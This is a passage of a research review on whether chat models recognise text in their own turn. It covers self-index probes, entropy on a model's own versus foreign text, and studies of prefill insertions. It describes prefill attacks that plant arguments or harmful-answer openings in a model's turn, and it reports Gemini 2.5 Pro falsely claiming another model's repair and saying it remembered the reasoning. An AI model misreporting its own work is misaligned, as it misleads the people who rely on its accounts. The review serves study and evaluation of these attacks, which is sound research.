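The three versions sometimes differ in more than the role name. Many templates add something to an earlier assistant message, including those of all seven models that passed the authorship question. Five of these seven templates add an empty reasoning block before the text, and the two gpt-oss templates add a tag for the final-answer channel. Of the 13 models with the self-index, 11 have a template that adds something, while most of the 12 models without it have templates that add nothing.

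The Qwen3.8-27B template has an option that leaves out the empty block. With this option on and reasoning off, the assistant version stood apart at only 9 of the 64 layers, all in the first fifth, and the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. The study doesn't count marks in the first third of the layers, so by its criterion the model would no longer have a self-index in this mode. With reasoning on, much of the mark remained, and the model still answered "you" for 63% of assistant-role texts. The gpt-oss models depended less on the added tokens. Hiding those tokens from the rest of the input lowered the rate of "you" from 77% to 61% in the smaller model and from 97% to 94% in the larger one.

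Li and colleagues argue that formatting can't explain the self-index, because installing it works on user messages, which lack that formatting. But the installed values come from an assistant version of the message that does have the formatting, so they may carry its effects. Their better argument is that Phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B have the self-index even though their templates add no such formatting. However, neither model recognises its own messages.

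An empty reasoning block is part of how a template marks an assistant message, so these results are compatible with the role view. They suggest that Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning identifies its own turn mainly by the block and relies little on the word "assistant". Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but no self-index. The researchers infer that architecture alone doesn't produce the mark and suggest that it may come from reinforcement learning on agent tasks. But the older templates don't add the block, which complicates the comparison because the models differ in formatting as well as training.

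### Why this doesn't contradict the role probes

Ye and colleagues found that style outweighs the role marker in a model's activations. This seems to conflict with models having a strong internal mark for the assistant role. Both studies include gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The role probes scored these models' replies as mostly assistant text even inside tool markers, yet both models usually identify neutral text in the assistant role as their own.

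Both findings can be true because the studies measure different things. The self-index study uses neutral text and changes only the marker, so style and marker never conflict. It can show that the marker leaves a trace and that the model uses it, but not how much of that trace would survive in text that reads like a user's question or another program's output. The role-probe study creates this conflict and shows which signal is stronger in the activations. But its probes measure how much a passage resembles text under each marker, and they weren't designed to test whether the assistant role is distinct from all others. To connect the two studies, researchers could put text with a strong user style in the assistant turn, then measure both the self-index and the model's answer to the authorship question.

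Ye and colleagues also found that in gpt-oss-20b, unmarked text near the start of the input scored almost 100% as system text, while a real system message that began at the hundredth token scored only 5%. This may matter for the self-index study, because its main test puts every text at the start of the conversation. The user and system versions may be unusually similar there, and an assistant message is an unusual way to begin. The study also includes a version in which a user's request comes first, but some templates, including those of Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss-20b, drop a system message that follows a user message. For these models, all three roles can be compared only at the start of the conversation.

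Ye and colleagues also suggest why the assistant role might stand apart without any sense of self. When developers mask the loss on user and tool messages, the model only has to interpret those messages, but on assistant text it also has to predict each next token. Training could therefore make its internal states on assistant text differ from its states on all the text it only reads. In reply to a similar objection, Li and colleagues note that the 12 models without a self-index were also trained on templates that mark the assistant's turns. Such training therefore isn't enough to produce the mark, but it may contribute. If it does, the mark might at first have distinguished the kind of text the model has to produce, and some models might then have learned to use it to answer questions about who wrote a message.

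### The models without the mark

The 12 models without a self-index are evidence against the role view as a claim about chat models in general. In these models, the assistant role does not stand out from the other two, and none recognises assistant-role text when asked. Neither scores on a graduate-level science test nor the number of parameters a model uses per token predicts which models have the mark. Models with more total parameters are somewhat more likely to have it.

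A model without a self-index may still have different states for assistant and user text, but they differ no more than its states for user and system text. The result can also depend on whether a user's request comes before the text. Google's Gemma-4-31B has no self-index when the text comes first. When a request comes before it, the model has a self-index at 40 of 60 layers at the start of its answer and recognises its own messages. With the request first, 13 of 17 models have a self-index, though the classification of four of the 17 comes from the main test.

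A model may also track whether earlier text came from the current speaker without having a permanent mark for itself. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied conversations in which a user and an assistant take turns describing fictional characters. They trained classifiers to read the characters' traits from the activations of Qwen3-32B, which isn't among the 25 models. One part of the activations held information about characters that the current speaker had described earlier, whether that speaker was the user or the assistant. They found no part reserved for the assistant in both kinds of turn.

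Bogdan and Lindsey also found that a model can represent information without using it for a given task. The activations on one character's description also contained the previous character's traits, but the model didn't use that copy to answer simple questions such as who was tall. Similarly, the six models that have the self-index but can't name the writer may not be using the index for that task.

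If the self-index makes a model lenient toward text in its own turn, models with it should show more self-attribution bias than models without it. Nobody has yet run the rating experiments on both groups. Even in models that have it, the self-index can't fully explain the ratings of code. It appears on any text in the assistant role, including text the researchers wrote, but Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues found that the leniency toward code mostly disappeared when another model had written the patch.

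## Whether the effect comes from the role or from having written the text

The self-index doesn't depend on who wrote a text, but leniency toward code does, so role and authorship may have separate effects. Separating them requires a measurement that works for any text in any role without asking the model a question. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) uses the entropy of the model's predictions for this.

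### How certain a model is while it reads

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, whether it is writing or reading:

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ · ln pᵥ,

where pᵥ is the probability of token v and the unit is the nat. Suppose that only four tokens are possible. An undecided model and a nearly certain one then have these entropies:

25%, 25%, 25%, 25%: H = −4 · 0.25 · ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39 nats

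97%, 1%, 1%, 1%: H = −0.97 · ln 0.97 − 3 · 0.01 · ln 0.01 ≈ 0.17 nats

Surprise is −ln p for the token that actually comes next. The studies of self-preference used perplexity, which is based on average surprise. When a model gives a high probability to the wrong token, entropy is low but surprise is high.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model Meta released in 2024, had a median entropy of 0.02 nats when writing its own replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. This comparison changes the author, role, format and kind of text at once, so it can't show which of them matters.

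### Five models read one another's answers

Asvin G. and Lindsey therefore varied authorship and role independently. They collected answers to 20 questions, such as "What is dark matter?", from Llama and four other chat models: Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-1.5-34B. They then gave Llama every answer in an assistant turn, in a user turn and without any chat template.

In all three formats, Llama had clearly lower entropy on its own answers than on answers it had not written. Placing text in the assistant turn also lowered entropy, so authorship and role each had an effect without the other. The gap between Llama's own answers and the others was largest in the assistant turn, so the two factors also strengthen each other.

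The base version of Llama, which had no chat training, was given the same answers. Its entropy was about the same whoever had written them, and the format made only a modest difference. This suggests that the chat model's answers aren't simply easier to predict. But the base model wrote none of the answers, so this doesn't test whether a base model recognises its own text.

A reciprocal test gives better evidence. All five chat models read all the answers, with the answers placed in the assistant turn, and each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers were just more predictable than the rest, Qwen should also have been more certain reading Llama's answers than its own.

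The result held when the researchers told all five models to write and read as pirates or as scientists. Llama also wrote under eight personas and read the texts under each of them. Its entropy was lowest when the same persona wrote and read the text, and lowest of all when that persona was the default assistant.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) offers a rival explanation for the low entropy of chat models. It converts entropy into a branching factor, exp(H), which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between. In the two examples above, this would be 4 and about 1.2. Chat training typically divides the branching factor by two to five, but a base model's branching factor also drops quickly after a short opening in the style of a chat assistant. Training may therefore mostly steer a model toward low-entropy kinds of text that it could already produce. This would explain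 why chat text has low entropy in general. Qwen's and Llama's answers are both in chat style, however, so it would explain why Qwen's entropy is lower on its own answers than on Llama's only if each model also has its own low-entropy kind of text.

The gap between a model's own text and foreign text grew with model size, from essentially zero at about 2 billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats at about 70 billion. But the foreign answers always came from the same five large models, so a small model's own answers probably also differed from them in quality.

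### What each stage of training adds

Asvin G. and Lindsey tested four checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, to find out when the effect appears. The base model first goes through supervised training. Next comes direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. At each stage, the researchers gave the model its own answers and those of the five chat models to read.

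| Checkpoint | Entropy on own text, assistant turn | Entropy on own text, user turn or no template |
|---|---|---|
| Base | About the same as on foreign text | About the same |
| After supervised training | Lower | Higher |
| After preference training | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the gap widening most here |

After supervised training, OLMo had an advantage on its own text only when the text had the assistant marker. Preference training extended that advantage to text without the marker, and reinforcement learning increased it.

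A model can apparently learn this without practice on its own output, since the first two stages train mainly on text from elsewhere. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), OLMo 3's preference data contains 260,000 pairs of answers. In 125,000 of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), found that imitating the larger Qwen model's answers made their model worse, while learning to prefer them over the smaller model's answers improved its mathematics and code. The contrast between the answers evidently taught the model something that imitation did not. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that preference training may also extend recognition beyond the assistant turn, but they cannot fully explain why.

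This evidence is incomplete because the reciprocal test was run on five finished models, not on the checkpoints. Each checkpoint read its own answers, so both the reader and the text changed from one stage to the next. Preference training could have made OLMo's answers more uniform, which might make them easier for any model to predict. Having the supervised checkpoint read the later checkpoints' answers would test this.

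Taken at face value, the OLMo checkpoints partly support each of the three views. After supervised training, the effect appeared only with the assistant marker, which fits the role view. The text view fits better after preference training, when the model's own text had lower entropy in every format. Supporters of the placement view can argue that the whole pattern came from training and changed with it, as a habit would. Two studies of role and authorship could therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be right about the models they tested.

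### The part that surprise plays

Asvin G. and Lindsey propose that a model's own text makes it more certain because the model keeps track of how surprising the latest tokens were and narrows its predictions when they were unsurprising. The base version of Llama already does this to some extent. When it generated text at a low temperature, a setting that favours likely tokens, its entropy fell as the text grew longer.

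In a more controlled test, they kept the context fixed, added a single token and measured how the entropy changed from H to H′. They tried likely and unlikely tokens and found an approximately linear relation:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β.

Here S is the surprise of the added token. A token drawn from the model's own predictions has an average surprise of H, so (S − H) / H measures how much more surprising the token was than expected, relative to H. If H is 2 nats and S is 3, the ratio is 0.5. The slope a was similar for the base model on web text, the chat model on web text and the chat model in a conversation. The intercept β was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in conversations, so in a conversation even a token that is exactly as surprising as expected makes the model more certain.

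The conversation measurements all come from the start of a reply, though. The first word of an answer often determines much of what follows, so the drop may partly come from measuring there.

The researchers also pushed the model's activations directly toward the states that normally accompany surprising tokens, which raised entropy. Pushing them in the opposite direction lowered it. Changing the model's internal representation of entropy itself had almost no such effect.

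A model's own writing contains few surprises for it, which keeps its entropy low, while another model's writing contains more. This mechanism doesn't require the model to represent who wrote a text. It resembles Wataoka and colleagues' explanation that self-preference comes from familiarity. But surprise accounts for only part of the effect, and Asvin G. and Lindsey say they don't know how the model distinguishes its own text from other text overall.

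One control experiment kept the model and chat format the same but replaced the model's earlier replies with replies from Qwen-2.5-3B. The directions in which the activations encode entropy and surprise were then nearly unrelated to those for the model's own replies. Unlike the self-index, this internal difference depends on who wrote the assistant text. However, Qwen-2.5-3B is a much smaller model, so the quality of its replies may have contributed.

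### The right words after the wrong question

Text can come from the model and still not be what it would have written at that point. To study this, the researchers paired open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", with specific ones, such as a request to describe haggis. The eight pairs covered subjects from sports to philosophers.

The researchers first sampled 50 answers to each open request. In all eight subjects, the chat model settled on one topic far more often than the base model did. Its choice was therefore largely predictable before it began writing, which they call commitment to a topic.

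They then took the first few words of Llama's own answer to each specific request, such as "Haggis is", and used them as a prefill. The prefill followed either the specific request, where Llama would have written it anyway, or the open one, where Llama would usually have chosen another topic. In the chat model, the entropy of the continuation was higher after the open request in all eight subjects. One sentence in the body of the paper states the opposite, but the figure, abstract and discussion all report higher entropy when the prefill differs from what Llama would have written. In the base model the effect was reversed, possibly because the prefill narrowed a wide range of possible answers.

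The two conditions differed in how well the prefilled words fitted the question. In both, Llama had originally generated the words and they were in the assistant turn, so neither the role marker nor the style of the words can explain the difference in results.

The topic may not have been responsible. Someone asked to think of a food would probably start with "One food I find interesting is", so "Haggis is" is an unusual way to begin, too. Open requests may also lead to less predictable answers. Prefilling "Pizza is" for a model that usually picks pizza would help separate these explanations.

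### Certainty is not endorsement

A model may not identify a text as its own even when its entropy on the text is low, meaning it predicts each next word with high confidence. Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct short texts in a user message and asked whether it had written them. The model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own news summaries. For famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, the probability was close to zero, even though the model has memorized them so well that its entropy on them is very low.

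The code ratings also suggest that low entropy alone is not enough to produce leniency. Llama had lower entropy on its own text even in the user turn, but the models that Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues tested were not especially lenient toward their own patches there. The two studies used different models, so measuring entropy and ratings on the same patches would be a better test.

The choice of models also seriously limits the findings. Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 date from 2024, and Asvin G. and Lindsey say the models in their comparisons are well behind the frontier. They used simple questions and no agent tasks, in which a model's own words alternate with long tool outputs and files. Nobody knows whether the effect also occurs in those tasks.

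### Is the assistant a privileged character?

The title *From Simulation to Enaction* refers to a broader debate about how a language model relates to the assistant. On the simulation view, the model can continue the text of any character, and the assistant is just the character that chat training selects. On the enaction view, training gives the model a special relation to the assistant, and the model treats the assistant's words as its own actions.

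*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out the case for simulation. A model learns to imitate all kinds of people during pre-training, and chat training rewards behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person could show. Adapting an existing character is therefore a simpler way to fit the new data than building an agent from scratch. Evidence from models' activations supports this. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the activations that tracks how assistant-like a model is. *The Persona Selection Model* notes that base models already have this direction, where it represents helpful human characters. During a conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B gradually moved away from the assistant end of this direction.

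In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a model has representations reserved for the assistant. They had a model write dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant each felt a randomly chosen emotion, then examined Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations during both speakers' turns. Claude represented the current speaker's emotion in nearly the same way for the human and the assistant. It represented the other speaker's emotion along different directions, which the human and the assistant also shared. Replacing the two with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave similar results. Bogdan and Lindsey's study of fictional characters likewise found no part of the activations reserved for the assistant.

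Those who think the assistant role is privileged point first to training, which mostly rewards only the assistant's words. They can also point to signs of the assistant outside its own turn. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which a user flips a coin to decide whether to give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless probability problem or ask it to help poison a city's water. The model continues the user's message, so it only has to predict how the coin lands. It wrote "heads", which leads to the harmless task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference held across 50 variants of the test, while the base model typically gave both outcomes about equal probability.

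*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) adds evidence from inside the model, using a tool called the Jacobian lens that lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later. In one test, a user wrote that they had taken Tylenol and no longer felt pain. At the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", the chat model's list included "safe" after a dose of 1,000 mg and "dangerous" after 8,000 mg. The base model's list had words like "pain" and "now" for both doses. The chat model was apparently computing the assistant's reaction while still processing the user's message.

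The same researchers prefilled answers in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose an option it had earlier rejected, on questions with no agreed answer. The word "BUT" then became much more prominent in the lens than it did in the base model or after a prefilled factual error. Yet the model argued for the prefilled option in 88% of cases. After prefilled factual errors and answers that were clearly wrong for a third person, it argued for the prefilled text only 3% of the time. A model can therefore go along with text in the assistant turn while showing an internal sign of conflict, which is another reason not to treat continuation as endorsement.

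Asvin G. found a different kind of privilege in Llama. Told to be a pirate, a dragon or one of 20 other characters, the model judged whether it had written various summaries. For the more distinctive characters, one of the best predictors of a claim was how much more certain the model was as that character than as the default assistant:

ΔH = H_assistant(text) − H_character(text).

Few other characters worked as well as the assistant in this formula. For seven of the eight most distinctive characters, the assistant ranked among the best three of 23 reference characters, but for characters close to the assistant, it ranked between 15th and 22nd. These results are correlations from a single model. A one-line instruction to be a pirate may also leave much of the trained assistant in place, which would make the assistant a natural point of comparison.

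Supporters of the simulation view can answer the coin flip with what Marks and colleagues call "persona leakage", in which training strengthens the assistant's traits so much that they also affect text for other characters. The Tylenol result may occur simply because the model normally doesn't have to predict the user's words in chat training, so it can use its activations on them to prepare its reply.

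Both replies concede that training gives the assistant an influence that no other character has. The remaining dispute is whether the model has a special relation to the assistant or the assistant is just a very well-practised role. The emotion study is strong evidence that the two speakers share much of the same machinery, but it can't settle the dispute, because its dialogues were scripted and its assistants were often in moods unlike Claude's usual one. If the assistant's privileged status depends on the model reading its own words, as the entropy results suggest, the test would have to use replies that Claude actually wrote.

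## Whether models notice and disown text put in their turn

Some recent Claude models notice a fair share of the text that researchers insert into their turns, while several other models notice almost none. The assistant marker alone therefore doesn't settle whether a model accepts a passage as its own words. Researchers test this by asking the model whether it wrote the passage, or by leaving the question out and watching what the model does next. Models often drop an inserted opinion without flagging it as inserted, so dropping the opinion doesn't show that a model has disowned the text.

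### Indie games or blockbuster games

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used low-stakes questions because a model that breaks off a harmful text may just be refusing to write such things, whoever started it. They had GPT-5 generate everyday choices, such as tea or coffee, and kept 1,527 after removing duplicates. To find steady preferences, they asked each model seven rewordings of every question and kept, for that model, only the questions on which it chose the same option every time. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

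For example, Opus 4.5 picks indie games when asked to choose between indie and blockbuster games. The researchers then inserted an argument for blockbusters in one of three places. The first was the model's reasoning, where they inserted a passage about the scale and polish of blockbusters that broke off mid-sentence, and the model had to continue it before answering. The second was the start of the answer, where they wrote roughly the first 25 words and again broke off. The third was an earlier turn, where they inserted a complete reply, followed by a user message asking for one final answer. In the printed examples, Opus 4.5 returned to indie games all three times.

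In the main tests, the tested model had written the insertions itself, but in a separate conversation where it was told which option to argue for. Because it hadn't written them in the test conversation, the researchers counted "not me" as the right answer.

They scored two things. For detection, a follow-up message explained that someone might have inserted text and asked for an immediate "me" or "not me", with no reasoning. For resistance, GPT-5 judged whether the model's final position departed from the inserted one. To account for false alarms, they also put the detection question to the model about untouched replies and calculated

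balanced accuracy = ½ · [P("not me" | inserted) + P("me" | untouched)].

Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% at detecting inserted reasoning, compared with 50% for guessing, because it flagged about a third of the insertions and none of the untouched replies. It also resisted 48.6% of these insertions.

| What the researchers inserted | Opus 4.5 flags it | Flags it but goes along with it | Drops it without flagging it |
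|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Claude Opus 4.5 accepted most insertions as its own, including 91% of the invented earlier replies. This fits the idea that the role marker sets a default that other evidence can override. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged more insertions than Opus 4.5 did, catching 89% of inserted reasoning and 66% of inserted openings, with a few false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost nothing.

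These rates depend heavily on how the model is asked. When the researchers asked Opus 4.5 only whether it had written every word, without mentioning insertion attacks, it detected fewer insertions. When they let it reason first or explained how insertion works, it detected many more, reaching 95% on inserted reasoning under the strongest prompting. A warning in the system prompt also raised both detection and resistance. But in untouched conversations with an earlier reply, the warning also raised the rate at which the model abandoned its own answer, from 1% to 12%.

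### Style affects detection, preference affects resistance

Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08) across models, kinds of insertion and directions of argument. But that figure compares average rates, and the two can still be correlated within one condition. Judging by the numbers for inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted roughly two thirds of the insertions it flagged and well under half of those it didn't.

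To find out what drives each of them, Wang and colleagues changed two features of the insertions. Some argued for the option the model already preferred, others for the opposite one. Some kept the tested model's wording, while in others a different model had rephrased the same arguments. Leaving out some smaller terms, they fitted

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ · opposite + β₂ · rephrased,

where p is the probability of detection or of resistance, and "opposite" and "rephrased" are each 1 or 0. The number exp(β₁) then tells us by what factor the odds p / (1 − p) grow when the insertion argues against the model's preference.

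For Opus 4.5, an opposing argument multiplied the odds of resistance by 32 but the odds of detection by only 1.7. Another model's wording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 and had little or no effect on resistance. Detection also depended on style in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. In Gemini 3 Flash, rephrasing had no effect on detection, but an opposing argument had a large effect.

The effect on resistance isn't surprising, because a model that ignored every insertion and gave its usual answer would "resist" all the opposing insertions and none of the agreeing ones, even if it couldn't tell who wrote them. Resistance also rose steeply with how consistently Opus 4.5 had preferred an option, while detection stayed flat. Much of the resistance is probably the model giving its usual answer, as the placement view would predict. Detection fits the text view better, at least for the Claude models.

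Some models rarely flag inserted text unless its style is very unusual. The researchers had the insertions rewritten in pirate dialect, in capital letters, and in a cute internet slang full of stutters and misspellings. Opus 4.5 flagged 93% of the pirate texts, Gemma 3 27B flagged 33%, and DeepSeek V3 flagged none. Gemma also flagged 96% of the slang texts. Such texts may also draw a model into role-play, so these rates aren't comparable with the others, but they show that Gemma can flag insertions despite its near-zero score on ordinary ones.

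### Dropping a text without disowning it

When Opus 4.5 resisted the inserted text, it often described the text as its own earlier view. In one conversation, the researchers wrote a reply in favour of an open-plan office and inserted it as the model's own. When asked for a final answer, the model chose a private nook and explained that its "first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially".

The same thing happened on higher-stakes questions about ethics and how the model would describe itself. Resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, but balanced accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to chance. One inserted reply argued that it was wrong to wake a niece for school. Opus 4.5 reversed this position and attributed the earlier reply to its own overthinking. Of 493 high-stakes continuations that resisted the insertion, essentially none identified it as someone else's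 text.

This supports defenders of the role view who reply that a model can accept that it wrote a statement and still retract it. Resistance therefore doesn't prove that the model noticed the insertion. On these questions, the model seems to have accepted the text as its own but refused to stand by it.

The reverse confusion is also possible, because a model may disown a text for being objectionable. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026, *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*) inserted the beginnings of harmful answers into the turns of ten open-weight models, then asked each model whether it had said that intentionally or by accident. When the insertion had changed whether a model refused, the models said they had intended 25.3% of the resulting replies. When they disowned a reply, they mostly cited safety rules or said they hadn't meant it.

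In six of the models, the researchers suppressed an internal direction tied to refusal. Those models then claimed inserted and ordinary replies as their own at nearly the same rate, although edits along random directions also closed part of the gap in several of them. When the inserted replies were harmless, the Qwen models no longer really distinguished them from ordinary replies, while the Gemma models still did. This suggests that the Qwen models had disowned inserted replies mostly because of their content.

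The wording of the question mattered here too. When Nguyen and colleagues asked instead whether anyone had tampered with the response, three Qwen models answered no nearly every time, whether or not anyone had. Training a model to answer more accurately about intention didn't improve its answers about tampering. I would expect such training to carry over if the models had based both answers on one general sense of what they had written.

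### Misleading cues

A model can also judge authorship from evidence that has little to do with it. Wang and colleagues had six models carry out coding tasks, simulated office tasks and ordinary chats, then showed each model its own transcripts and those of the others. Accuracy varied widely with the task and the wording of the question. With one wording, Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 80% on coding and 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% and 74%. With another wording, which required reasoning first, Opus 4.5 fell to 52% on coding.

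Some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a coding transcript as their own if the work had succeeded. When shown a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed it and falsely added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful repairs.

Hidden formatting also had an effect. The software that replayed the transcripts had attached a coded tag to some of GPT-5.2's messages. The tested models received the tag, but people couldn't see it in the normal transcript viewer. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited this tag as its reason for answering "not me". On chats, its attribution rate differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the tags were there. On coding tasks, the difference was 8.5 points in the opposite direction, but that is about four transcripts out of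 47.

A visible tag may also have helped models detect inserted text in the test with everyday preferences. In Claude models, the researchers could insert reasoning only as ordinary text after an opening "thinking" tag. Opus 4.5 cited the unusual structure, mainly this tag, in 97% of its explanations for flagging such replies. But the two untouched replies printed for comparison also contain the tag. If the other untouched replies did too, the model couldn't have used the tag to tell which replies were genuine, and its stated reason was wrong or incomplete.

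It's also unclear how precisely a model interprets "me". In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, with no system prompt. The models could name their family but not their version or size class. Wang and colleagues excluded transcripts by other Claude models from the comparison for Claude because models in one family write so similarly. A Claude model's answer of "me" may therefore mean little more than that the text sounds like Claude.

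### When nobody asks

All of these detection rates come from asking the models. To see what models do unprompted, the same researchers took 198 conversations from two public collections and replaced one assistant message in each with text from another source. Of the 14 models they tested, Claude Opus 4.6 did best when asked how likely it was that a given message had been replaced, with an AUROC of 0.80. GPT-4o and two smaller OpenAI models scored below 0.5, which means they tended to find the replaced messages less suspicious than the originals. None of the tested models had written the originals either, so the test measures whether a model can spot a message that doesn't fit the conversation more than whether it can recognise its own writing.

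When the researchers just asked the models to continue, fewer than 1% of each model's replies explicitly mentioned tampering. One conversation about a Holocaust denier contained a stray passage on the programming tool LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of an insertion at 100% when asked, but when told to continue, it carried on with the conversation without mentioning the passage.

In one exception, Opus 4.5 objected that inserted replies confessing to fraud were "not things I would actually say". Africa, Souly and colleagues, who were part of the same team, had described the ability to notice insertions as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous in an earlier post, *Prefill awareness*. So if a model doesn't mention an insertion, that is weak evidence that it takes the text to be its own.

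### Comparing a reply with a stored intention

Although a model's input doesn't record which text the model wrote, the model could notice an insertion by working out what it would have said and comparing that with the text in its turn. Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for such a comparison in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, and uses them to process later tokens. Llama largely settles on a topic before it starts a reply, so the results stored for the user's question might already contain Llama's intention. The researchers told Llama to answer a request and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of the answer. Before Llama reported, they replaced the stored results for the user's words with those from a different request.

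In one test, Llama freely answered "Think of a food" and correctly reported no prefill. The researchers then swapped in the stored results from a request to describe haggis, and Llama reported a prefill that hadn't happened. This worked for all eight subjects they tried, at some choice of timing.

The opposite test started with a real prefill, "Haggis is", after the open request. In the five subjects where short prefills reliably triggered detection, Llama gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that its answer had been prefilled. Swapping in a stored request that matched the inserted topic lowered the probability to below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth.

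The swap worked even when made after the answer was complete, just before Llama gave its verdict, so Llama seems to make the comparison only when it has to report on it. The researchers also split the effect of the swap into a part along the model's internal directions for entropy and surprise, and a remainder. The first part left the verdict unchanged, and the remainder reproduced the whole effect. The rise in entropy after an unexpected prefill must therefore depend on something else. An insertion could change a model's predictions without the model being able to report it, or the model could report an insertion that doesn't change its predictions.

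The stored results give Llama a record of what it was likely to generate, which it can compare with the reply in its turn. They would be the same if a person had typed the reply, so this doesn't mean that Llama remembers writing it.

Part of the result has a simpler explanation, however. The swap replaces everything stored at the user's words, including the request itself. "Haggis is" fits a request to describe haggis and an answer about pizza doesn't, so Llama might only have checked whether the answer matched the question. That can't explain why it flagged "Haggis is" after the open request, which the answer also fits, since haggis is a food. But the swap still doesn't isolate an intention from the question that gave rise to it.

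### Planting the intention

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 would disown a word put in its turn. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind. He left that question in place but forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread". When the next message asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", Opus 4.1 typically called it an accident.

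Lindsey then repeated the exchange, but added the activation pattern for the forced word while the model was reading the sentence, before the word appeared. The model now often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason why it had come to mind. In the "bread" example, it gave a reason but then found it bizarre and took it back.

The test covered 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern for a different word controlled for the disturbance itself. Adding the forced word's pattern only after the word appeared, during the follow-up question, had no similar effect. So the model's answer depends on what it was representing before the word appeared. The effect was stronger in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 than in other Claude models.

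The question about an accident tests intention more than authorship, since people also say things by accident. The planted pattern may also have worked by making "bread" seem less out of place next to the sentence, without the model checking what it had intended. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise this kind of objection to a related test, in which models have to detect tampering with their internal states. They found that models couldn't reliably tell this tampering from changes to the input, which suggests they were detecting anomalies in general.

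Prompting also affects the results of that related test. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detected 0.3% of planted concepts at first and 39.9% with a more informative prompt. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) repeated a year of such experiments on many models and called the results "fairly messy", because factors other than introspection could explain much of them. The most promising candidates for introspection are models whose internals only their developers can access, so outsiders can't settle whether Claude is different.

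Whether this counts as introspection may not matter much for the question of authorship. A mismatch between a reply and what the model was likely to say is evidence about who wrote the reply, however the model detects the mismatch. Neither the role marker nor the self-index provides this evidence.

### What an experiment with inserted text measures

Many of the experiments on commitment use text that the researchers wrote or took from another model. If a model recognises some of it as foreign, its behaviour after a prefill may differ from its behaviour after its own words. Suppose a model disowns a share d of the insertions. The average effect that an experiment measures is then

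E = (1 − d) · E_accepted + d · E_disowned.

If accepted text raises a rating by one point and disowned text doesn't raise it at all, the measured effect is 0.91 points when the model disowns 9% of the insertions and 0.65 points when it disowns 35%. The real effect of a model's own words would be larger than the measured one. Claude models respond strongly to foreign wording, so disowning could partly explain why Khullar and colleagues found so little leniency toward other models' code. They didn't ask the models who had written the code, so how much it explains is unknown.

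The same problem affects safety evaluations that place misconduct in a model's turn and check whether the model continues it. In one such test by Wang and colleagues, Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts. If it stops because it thinks someone else began the misconduct, its good result is weak evidence that it would stop misconduct it had begun itself. But the 88% is hard to interpret, because the researchers had no transcripts of real misconduct by the same model for comparison. They recommend that evaluators report detection and resistance separately and that developers measure both before releasing a model.

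No one seems to have published a test of this kind on models released since June 2026. The latest models in the tests described here are Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. On the newest Claude models, outside researchers could repeat only the test that inserts a complete earlier reply, which is the kind of insertion Opus 4.5 flagged least often.

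## Whether the role of a memory file changes what an agent does

If a model uses roles to identify who wrote a text, a note it saved in an earlier session should affect it differently in an assistant message than in a user message or a tool result. No published experiment appears to have tested this by loading the same memory text under the system, user, assistant and tool roles. The closest studies mostly change a memory's wording, author or label and keep its role the same.

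### How agents load their memories

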